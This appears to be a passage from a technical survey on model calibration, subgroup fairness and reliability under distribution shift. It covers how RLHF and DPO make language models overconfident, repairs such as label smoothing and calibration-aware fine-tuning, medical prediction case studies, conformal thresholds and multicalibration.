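Suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the model chooses between two answers, exactly one of which is right. The first answer is right with probability $q$, and the model chooses it with probability $p$. The expected reward is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which is linear in $p$. With $q=0.7$, the reward is 0.58 at $p=0.7$ and 0.70 at $p=1$. The best policy is always to give the more likely answer, but the model's output probabilities then no longer show how likely that answer is to be right.

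RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and DPO builds in the same penalty. Let $\beta$ be its strength and $\pi_0$ the starting model. If 70% of people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If people prefer one of two answers 70% of the time, and the model starts out equally likely to give either, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ moves the odds to about 4,800 to 1. The DPO loss is a log loss, but it scores a prediction of which answer people will choose, not the model's probability of giving that answer. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this effect preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter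 whether or not that letter is right.

### Calibration over meanings

A base model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a user cares about the answer, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris, the confidence is 0.7. If the model is semantically calibrated, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

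Suppose that, on each of a set of questions, a language model gives a total probability of 70% to the different wordings of its most likely answer, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of all those wordings until they total 60% would reduce the average log loss on those questions by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's probabilities for answers, summed over wordings, are calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

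The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate how its answers will be distributed before it generates its first token. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for a problem that takes ten lines of working. Only the link between calibration and loss has been fully proved, and the rest of the theory depends on partial proofs and experiments.

The experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The most closely matched comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning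 were better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO. The scoring-rule account predicts this, but the DPO stage also used new training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

A model trained with log loss can still become overconfident if it trains for too long, as the image classifiers in the previous section did. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between those classifiers and language models to when developers usually stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out data and stop before it rises, while those who train image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

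Base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, even without further training. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead among the 50 samples. If 30 samples agree on a correct answer, the model's confidence is only 0.6. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder competition problems, so a single temperature could not have corrected both.

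### What instruction tuning and the chat template change

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the damage on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the answer letters. They ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's. The averages over the six models follow.

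| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, with template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the rise in ECE as 13.1% after instruction tuning and 15.8% once the template is added, but these are percentage points. Instruction tuning tripled the error, and with the template it was more than three and a half times the base level. The increase varied widely between models. With tuning and the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model. The Gemma model was right 58% of the time, so complete certainty in every answer would have produced about the same ECE.

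Measured by the Brier score, the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration. With the template, the tuned models' average score was 0.232. It would have been 0.191 if each model had used its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The base models scored 0.153, better than the 0.207 they would have had with the same kind of constant forecast.

The template matters more when someone asks a model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average for answers in the assistant's message, depending on how they asked, and ECE was 0.10 to 0.26 higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with an ECE 0.08 to 0.11 higher. A simple remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user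 had written it. Some overconfidence remains even then, as the average confidences in a question's four options still summed to between 135% and 243%.

Buyers can seldom look up how much calibration a chat model has lost. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older GPT-4 report included some.

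### Repairs, and whether they carry over

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss, which is a proper loss, but a proper loss favours true probabilities only on data similar to the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three base models on general instructions and tested them on MMLU. Gemma2-2B had an ECE of about 0.34 or 0.35 after training on each of three instruction sets, while Mistral-7B's ranged from 0.071 to 0.134.

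Their remedy, label smoothing, moves a share $\beta$ of the training target from the correct token to all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary equally. For a token with true probability $q$, the loss is then lowest at

$$p=(1-\beta)q+\frac{\beta}{K}.$$

The optimum is by design less confident than the true probabilities, which helps only a model that would otherwise be overconfident. With $\beta=0.1$, ECE on MMLU fell in all nine combinations of model and instruction set. After training on the Tulu3 set, for example, it fell from 0.050 to 0.012 for LLaMA3-8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma2-2B. Accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Llama models with one and three billion parameters benefited much less. Huang and colleagues explain that a model with small internal layers and a large vocabulary has difficulty concentrating its probability on one token, so it has less overconfidence to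 remove.

Xiao and colleagues took models already trained with RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned them on 3,000 exam questions, using log loss on the correct letter. Adding a penalty for calibration error made little difference, so the improvement in calibration seems to come mostly from returning to a proper scoring rule. They also tested the models on ARC-Challenge, the science questions from the previous section, which were not used for fine-tuning. Accuracy rose for all four models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. A variant that also trained on the text of the questions raised the Llama model's accuracy on the exams used for fine-tuning from 62% to 83%, but on ARC-Challenge it was no more accurate than the simpler version and had a higher ECE.

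*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Xiao's, set a harder test by training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and testing on multiple-choice exams. Their method, CALM, has two levels. The lower level applies a separate scale and shift to each token in the vocabulary, then fits the model's weights with log loss. The upper level chooses those scales and shifts to make predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible. The table gives ECE for the same four models in both studies.

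| Trained on → tested on | Repair | Llama-3.1-Tulu | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams → ARC-Challenge | None | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.099 |
| | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Alpaca → exams | None | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
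| | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| | CALM | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning on one set of exams worked well on another. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, however, left Vicuna and OLMo 2 worse calibrated than no repair. In the harder test, temperature scaling worsened the calibration of two models but gave the best result for OLMo 2.

CALM lowered calibration error for every model, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, which allowed a loss of this size. Results also varied noticeably between repeated runs for Llama and Mistral.

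When trained on one trivia collection and tested on another, CALM lowered the average error on open-ended questions from 0.085 to 0.067, mostly through gains on Vicuna and Mistral. Label smoothing did badly in the same test, with errors from 0.30 to 1.00, so its good results on multiple-choice exams do not extend to every format.

Another option is to change the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) compared reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers with a version that also rewards calibration. Both versions used HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, for training. On three other datasets, ECE rose 9.0% from the starting model's level with the correctness-only reward and fell 31.1% when calibration was also rewarded. These are relative changes, unlike the percentages for MMLU above. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by a relative 22.7% with the calibration reward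 and 32.1% without it. Accuracy on the other datasets barely changed in either case.

A similarly named method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, instead trains models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested it on 12 models in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. One version used ordinary log loss on sampled numbers. On 12 families of distributions absent from training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four, though some models became worse at arithmetic. Log loss can teach a model to spread its outputs in requested proportions, but this doesn't show that the model's confidence in a factual answer is right.

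### Ranking one's own answers and stating a probability

A model can also learn to predict whether its own answer will be right. Correct answers are then the positive cases for AUROC.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict from a trivia question alone whether they could answer it. On three other tasks, the predicted probabilities were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. They were low for nearly every question on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. AUROC still rose with model size on all three tasks, so the predictions transferred better as a ranking than as probabilities. Training on more varied tasks improved calibration but made the models overconfident instead of underconfident.

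*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found the same split between ranking and calibration when it tested confidence methods on factual questions after training on mathematics. One method, which needs no training, measures confidence as the share of repeated samples that agree. It ranked answers fairly well (AUROC 0.739) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.322). A separate companion model, trained to predict correctness, stayed well calibrated and still ranked competitively. Poor calibration was therefore a weakness of particular methods, not an unavoidable result of changing tasks.

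Transfer can reduce ranking quality even when calibration holds up. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained a probe on a model's internal features to predict correctness in French, then applied it to other languages. AUROC fell fairly steadily as the languages became more distant from French. Calibration followed no such pattern, holding up in some settings and deteriorating sharply in others. A team could therefore predict the loss of ranking quality from the target language, but would have to measure calibration. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent calibration gain when it transferred learned confidence between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

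In *CALIBER* (2026), the best-calibrated method often did not rank answers best. After training on mathematics, the CALIBER method had lower calibration error than the other methods on two new question sets, though some of them ranked answers slightly better. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, CALIBER ranked answers better (higher AUROC) than another method but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE). Accuracy on SimpleQA was only about 5%, so assigning every answer a confidence of 0.05 would have given almost perfect calibration.

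A model's confidence can also predict correctness better after it solves a problem than before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence at both points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 before, no better than guessing, and 0.791 after. For factual recall, the improvement was modest. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation that a model can anticipate its answer to a simple factual question but not the result of a long calculation.

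### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

Reward models rank other models' answers, and post-training keeps presenting them with new kinds of answer. In the usual design, the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the predicted probability that one of those answers is preferred to another. Comparisons within prompts therefore don't require a score of 2 to mean the same thing for two different prompts.

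*InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then compared each score with the answer's rank among the 100. The relation between score and rank differed across prompts, so the same score could put an answer near the top for one prompt and near the middle for another. *InfAlign* calls this miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between scores and ranks rather than between probabilities and observed frequencies.

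How a reward model computes its score affects which changes in the data it can handle. An explicit reward model adds a scoring head to a language model's features. An implicit one, which DPO produces as a by-product, scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that implicit models cope worse with changes in the tokens of an answer but as well or better with a change of subject, so testing only on new subjects would not reveal this weakness. In one mathematics test, both models chose the better answer about 97% of the time on familiar data. When the tokens changed, the explicit model chose it 98.8% of the time and the implicit one 51.5%, which is close to chance.

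Reinforcement learning adds its own shift, because the language model changes in response to the reward and may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a calibrated AI judge as the reward model by comparing its scores with an answer key throughout training. The judge's average estimate stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the language model did not learn to inflate it. The judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than an uncalibrated judge did, at every level of difficulty. The language model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger one in a longer run would have more opportunity to learn to produce answers that the judge overrates.

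## Groups that do worse after transfer

Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of 0.3, while the true rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. At a hospital where the groups are the same size, the overall rate is 0.3 and the model looks perfectly calibrated. At a hospital where group B makes up 80% of patients, the overall rate is $0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.4=0.36$, so the model seems to underestimate risk by 0.06. The rate within each group is the same at both hospitals, but the model's errors for the two groups cancel only when the groups are the same size.

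A correction based only on the overall figures can make calibration worse for one group. Raising every prediction to 0.36 would restore calibration on average, but it would overstate group A's risk by 0.16 instead of 0.10.

### What a lower AUROC in one group means

A pooled AUROC can also hide poor ranking within groups. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.2 to everyone in group A and 0.4 to everyone in group B. It ranks everyone in B above everyone in A but can't rank people within either group. If the groups are equally large, its AUROC is 0.62 overall but only 0.5 within each group.

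In *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool*, Archer, Relton and colleagues (2024) present a model that uses general practice records to estimate the risk that someone aged 65 or over will need hospital care for a fall or fracture within a year. They developed it on 660,417 people in Wales and tested it on 81,685 in and around Bradford, in northern England. The AUROC in Bradford was 0.816 overall but 0.643 among the severely frail.

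Archer and colleagues attribute the lower AUROC among severely frail people mainly to a narrower case mix, which is plausible. In Bradford, 10.5% of severely frail people had a recorded fall or fracture, compared with 0.6% of those classed as fit, so much of the overall AUROC probably comes from distinguishing frail people from fit ones. That contrast is absent when everyone being compared is severely frail.

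The model predicted more than twice as many falls in Bradford as were recorded, and the excess was most evident in people who were severely frail or underweight. Case mix does not explain this overprediction, because a narrow range of risks can lower a group's AUROC without making its average prediction too high.

### Four causes of harm to a group

A group can do worse after transfer because the target data include few of its members, because how common the outcome is among them has changed, because the hospital measures or labels them differently, or because the model inherited a bias from pretraining. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies.

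**Few target examples.** Collecting more data from a neglected group doesn't always help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured digits. They raised one group's share of the fine-tuning data from zero to 100% in ten-point steps, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

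Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the groups lie in the pretrained model's features. If, among patients with the same diagnosis, the chance that the features fall in any given region differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between two groups, then the accuracy of any classifier that uses only those features also differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the groups for that diagnosis. When $\varepsilon$ is small, this accuracy gap stays small whatever the groups' shares of the training data. The proof covers frozen features with a new head, and the study measured accuracy and loss, not calibration.

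The prior-odds correction for label shift can fail if prevalence changes in only one group. Suppose 20% of both younger and older patients have a condition at hospital A. At hospital B, where the groups are equally large, prevalence is still 20% among younger patients but 5% among older ones, or 12.5% overall. A correction based on the overall prevalence changes every score of 0.5 to 0.36. The correct scores would be 0.5 for younger patients and 0.17 for older ones.

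Archer and colleagues refitted the intercept and slope of eFalls for Bradford, which corrected its predictions on average but not reliably for each general practice. The average ratio of observed to predicted falls across practices was about 1, but the range they would expect for a single practice was still 0.48 to 2.16.

**Different measurement or labels.** The model overpredicted falls in Bradford partly because the records there classed 12.0% of people as severely frail, compared with 3.4% in Wales. The lower rate of falls in Bradford (2.9%, compared with 4.9% in Wales) does not fully explain the overprediction. The ratio of observed to predicted falls implies an average predicted risk of nearly 7% in Bradford, which is higher than the actual rate in Wales.

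Bradford's older people may really have been frailer, but the two regions also used different coding systems, which Archer and colleagues blame for some of the miscalibration. Coding can apparently matter a lot, since 41% of the Welsh group were recorded as former smokers, compared with only 16 of 81,685 people in Bradford. If coding also inflated recorded frailty, the remedy would be to align the records before adjusting anyone's risk.

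**Inherited bias.** *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies deepfake detectors, which classify face images as real or synthetic. With one threshold for everyone, a standard detector mistook real faces of Black women for fakes more than three times as often as real faces of White men. The paper distinguishes between the skin-tone and face-shape features that a model learns in pretraining and the group differences that it picks up when fine-tuned on unbalanced data.

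Their method freezes most of each pretrained weight matrix and trains a small remainder. It penalises differences between groups in the remainder's contribution and in the model's spatial features. Compared with the best earlier fairness method, it raised AUROC on unfamiliar image collections by 3.9 percentage points and reduced the disparity in false-positive rates by 10.2%. Because the method acts on both sources of bias, these overall gains don't show how much of the harm came from pretraining.

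### Why fairness at the source may not transfer

Fairness research often compares decisions or error rates across groups rather than calibration. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in every group. Equalized odds requires the same sensitivity and false-positive rate across groups. A model that meets either standard at hospital A can fail it at hospital B.

An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, explain one way this happens. Suppose a hospital uses several scanners, and let $\Delta_s$ be the gap in error rates between two groups on scanner $s$. The gap in the target is

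$$\Delta_T = \sum_s P_T(s)\,\Delta_s.$$

If the gap is zero on an old scanner and 0.20 on a new one, the overall gap is 0.02 at a hospital that takes 90% of its films on the old scanner and 0.18 at a hospital that takes only 10% on it, even though the model's performance on each scanner is the same at both hospitals. If the source hospital never had the new scanner, the gap can't be detected from its data.

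An and colleagues conclude that a model that is fair on every scanner stays fair when the mix of scanners changes, but this holds only if both groups use the scanners in the same proportions. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9 on the old scanner and 0.7 on the new one for both groups. If a hospital sends all of group A to the old scanner and all of group B to the new one, the model's sensitivity is 0.2 lower for group B.

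Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, ask how bad the disparity could become if each group's data can change only by a limited amount. One of their bounds is

$$\Delta(T) \le \Delta(S) + \sum_g L_g B_g,$$

where $B_g$ is the largest possible shift in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the fastest rate at which the disparity can grow with that shift. They compared their bounds with US census data, using income classifiers trained on each state's 2014 figures and reused on those from 2018. In general, the shift covers outcomes as well as inputs, so hospital B would need labelled patients from every group to estimate it. The bound would be least certain for the groups with the fewest labels.

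Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions using 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service. They measured how often the correct condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest gap in this rate between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

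To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph and compared each variable between the countries after weighting the data to balance that variable's causes. The Colombian patients were older. Three conditions also differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed too. For example, older women's cases of seborrheic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, had a median of three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

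Their second test shows that a fairness correction can widen the accuracy gap between groups in a new setting. They trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates in the general units reduced the gap there to 0.8 points but widened it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

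### Adapting a chest X-ray model

In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a foundation model's better features help every group. They froze Rad-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, and trained three kinds of adapter on MIMIC-CXR to detect eight findings. The simplest was a linear head for each finding. The second added a small neural network, and the third, attention pooling, combined features from four layers of Rad-DINO and from different parts of the image.

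Gupta and colleagues resampled the test films so that each group had the same number of films and the same prevalence of disease. They also tested how well each adapter's features could predict a patient's race. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Adapter | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Identifying Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads | 0.791 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Small neural network | 0.812 | 0.908 | 0.809 |
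| Attention pooling | 0.855 | 0.940 | 0.946 |

Attention pooling performed best for all eight findings, but it did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. Compared with linear heads, it reduced racial differences for lung lesions and increased them for pneumonia. Differences between frontal and side views mostly shrank, though not for atelectasis.

Differences in performance between groups were not larger when race was easier to predict from a model's features. When Gupta and colleagues pooled only early layers of Rad-DINO, race was hardest to predict, yet some of the largest differences appeared. Removing information about race from a model therefore does not guarantee equal performance. The study used one collection and measured only AUROC, so it does not show whether the adapters' probabilities were equally reliable for each group or whether the gaps would persist at another hospital.

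### New kinds of a familiar class

Some groups are missing from the training data. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories, then tested them on new subtypes of the same categories. Their largest test had 25 categories, such as dogs and fungi. The training images covered 383 subtypes, and the test added 3,872 new ones.

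For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, while average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Top-class expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.5 to 21.7 percentage points. With a frozen backbone pretrained on ImageNet, the gap in ECE between familiar and new subtypes was 12.8 points instead of 19.2.

Pretraining may not have caused all of that 6.4-point improvement. In tests on other collections, training a backbone on the finer labels and then freezing it changed the gap by up to about 6 points without any outside pretraining.

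The classifiers lost more confidence on poor-quality images than on unfamiliar subtypes. Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted images of familiar subtypes until accuracy fell by as much as it had on the new ones. Confidence fell by 18.6 points on the corrupted images, compared with 10.8 on the new subtypes. A hospital therefore can't count on a model to become suitably less confident when it meets an unfamiliar form of a disease, although this study tested only photographs.

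Temperature scaling fitted on familiar subtypes lowered the ECE on new subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points, leaving most of the error. Ranking also worsened in the three collections with the largest losses of accuracy, where the AUROC for separating correct predictions from mistakes fell by 0.15 to 0.18, a loss that rescaling the confidence cannot repair.

More varied training data helped. Models were less overconfident on new subtypes of categories that already had many familiar subtypes, such as dogs. When Su and colleagues increased the number of subtypes per category from one to four without changing the number of images, the calibration gap fell from 31 to 23 points. For a hospital with a limited budget, this favours labelling a few films from each of many kinds of patient over many films from one kind.

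### One threshold for every group

A classifier can return a prediction set, a list of the labels it has not ruled out, instead of a single label. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to choose the threshold for including a label, so that the sets reach a target coverage (the share of cases whose set contains the true label). The target applies to the average over all cases, so the sets can meet it even when coverage is low for a small group.

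In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) use photographs of birds to show that a model can come close to its overall coverage target while falling far short for a small group. In the training images, waterbirds nearly always appear over water. With a target of 90% and one threshold for all images, an ordinary model achieved 89% coverage overall but only 51% for waterbirds on land. Those birds made up 2.5% of the cases used to set the threshold, so coverage of 51% for them and 91% for the rest would still average 90%.

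Setting a separate threshold for each combination of bird and background raised coverage for the worst group to about 85% without changing the model or its scores. Octadion and colleagues also compared five training methods, four of them meant to help neglected groups, on four pretrained models and two image collections. Coverage for the worst group differed between training methods by as much as 36 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds.

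The "calibration" in the paper's title means this choice of threshold. It doesn't correct the model's probabilities, and it can raise coverage just by making the lists longer. In a task with two labels, a set containing both always includes the correct one but gives the user no information. Training still mattered, since methods designed to help neglected groups tended to give the worst group shorter lists once each group had its own threshold. Hospital B would also need to know each patient's group and have enough labelled cases from that group to set its threshold.

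### Fitting a multicalibrated model

Multicalibration corrects the probabilities themselves. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define it for a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, which may overlap. The collection might include women, people over 75, and women over 75 with diabetes. A model $f$ is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ if

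$$\left|P(Y=1\mid f(X)=v,\;X\in G)-v\right|\le\alpha$$

for every group $G$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every score $v$, leaving aside scores that very few members of the group receive. Calibration within each group is stronger than getting each group's average right, because it also has to hold at every score.

The fitting procedure can start from any existing model:

1. Round the scores so that many patients share each value.
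2. For every group and score, compare the score with the share of those patients who had the outcome.
3. If the difference is larger than $\alpha$, move the score of those patients to the observed share.
4. Check all the groups again, since a correction for women also changes the scores of some people over 75. Stop when no difference exceeds $\alpha$.

In the example that opened this section, the procedure finds that the observed rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and changes their scores from 0.3 to those values. This lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. Correcting a score that was wrong by $\delta$ for a share $m$ of the patients always lowers the Brier score by $m\delta^2$. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

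Checking the same labelled patients repeatedly can make the procedure fit noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use techniques from differential privacy, which limit any single patient's influence on the result. They also prove that multicalibration adds almost no squared error compared with the original model.

### Protection against a new mix of groups

A multicalibrated model can stay calibrated when the mix of groups changes. In the earlier example, men and women shared a score of 0.8 but had different true risks, so the score became miscalibrated when the mix of patients changed. If the true risk were 0.8 for both groups, the score would stay calibrated whatever the proportion of men and women.

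The general argument uses weights. Under covariate shift, let $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ be how much more common patients of type $x$ are in the target than in the source. The model's average error in the target is then a weighted average of its errors in the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[Y-f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_S[w(X)(Y-f(X))].$$

When group B grows from 50% to 80% of patients, its weight is 1.6 and group A's is 0.4. If every patient gets a score of 0.3, the average error is $0.5\times1.6\times0.1-0.5\times0.4\times0.1=0.06$, as before. If the two groups get separate scores of 0.2 and 0.4, both groups' errors are zero, so the overall error is zero for any weights.

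Statisticians usually estimate such weights separately for each target, a method known as propensity scoring. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) connects multicalibration to this problem. As *Multi-CATE* (2024) explains, universal adaptability means that a single model fitted on source data gives nearly unbiased averages for many possible targets, even if nobody knew during fitting how the mix would change.

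*HappyMap* (2023) requires the weights that turn the source into the target to belong to the class of weights that the fitting procedure covered. For an overall average, it is enough for the model's average error to be small under each of those weights. Keeping individual scores trustworthy requires full multicalibration, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a version of the result in which multicalibration itself carries over to the target.

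### Where the protection ends

The procedure can only correct groups that it can identify from the inputs. If patients without stable housing have a higher risk and the records don't include housing, their risk will be averaged with everyone else's. Predictions will then be too low at a hospital that treats more of these patients, even if the developer checked many groups defined by age and sex.

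Small groups need many labels. In the guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of labelled cases that suffices grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}},$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding more groups of the same size is cheap because of the logarithm. Reducing the smallest share from 10% to 1% raises the requirement about 32-fold, and halving the permitted error $\alpha$ raises it about 45-fold. Fewer cases may be enough in practice, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect reliable corrections from a handful of patients.

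Multicalibration gives no guarantee under conditional shift, and it can make a model's error larger. Suppose a new treatment lowers group B's rate from 0.4 to 0.2. The multicalibrated score of 0.4 is now too high by 0.2, whereas the original score of 0.3 would have been too high by only 0.1. The skin images and intensive care records that Schrouff and colleagues studied changed in more than their mix of ages and sexes, so a model multicalibrated only for age and sex would have had no guarantee in either transfer.

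### Equal calibration or equal error rates

Calibration within every group generally conflicts with equal error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance exceeds 50% will carry it needlessly on every dry day in the first city and never in the second.

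Equalising those false alarms would have required less accurate forecasts or different thresholds for the two cities. The same conflict arises for patients whenever groups have different rates of disease and the model cannot predict perfectly. If the scores are calibrated in each group, their average must differ between groups among people who have the disease, among those who don't, or both.

Whether calibration or equal false positive rates matter more depends on the decision. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a genetic test should not understate Ashkenazi Jews' risk merely to equalise false positives. In lending, where a group's lower repayment rate may reflect past discrimination, they accept that there can be reasons to depart from the calibrated probabilities.

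## Estimating reliability without target labels

Hospital B may have thousands of films on the day it starts using the software, but the diagnoses needed to check the scores can take months to arrive. Several methods estimate a model's performance from the unlabelled films alone. Each relies on an assumption about how B differs from hospital A, because the same unlabelled films are consistent with very different levels of performance.

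### Two hospitals with the same films

Afrin and Shihab prove this limit with two imaginary targets. Suppose every patient at hospital B has the same inputs and so gets the same score. In one version of B, a quarter of the patients are ill, and in the other, three-quarters are. The unlabelled data are identical in both versions, so any procedure for correcting the score must return the same number $q$ in both. Its calibration error is $|q-\tfrac14|$ in the first version and $|q-\tfrac34|$ in the second. The two errors add up to at least 1/2, so one of them must be at least 1/4.

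More unlabelled films would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that extra unlabelled cases make the estimate of the input distribution more precise but do not show how the inputs relate to the labels.

Knowing the target's overall outcome rate is not enough to determine calibration or ranking quality either. Suppose that half the cases score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and that both scores are correct at the source, so the overall rate there is 50%. In one target, nothing changes. In another, the risks are swapped, so cases scoring 0.25 have a risk of 0.75 and vice versa. Both targets have the same overall rate as the source, but the first has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.75, while the second has a calibration error of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.25.

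Afrin and Shihab study AI graders, for which the outcome rate is the share of answers that are right. Their example shows that the gap in this accuracy between source and target is not enough to determine whether the graders are still calibrated on the target. Measuring the gap also requires target labels.

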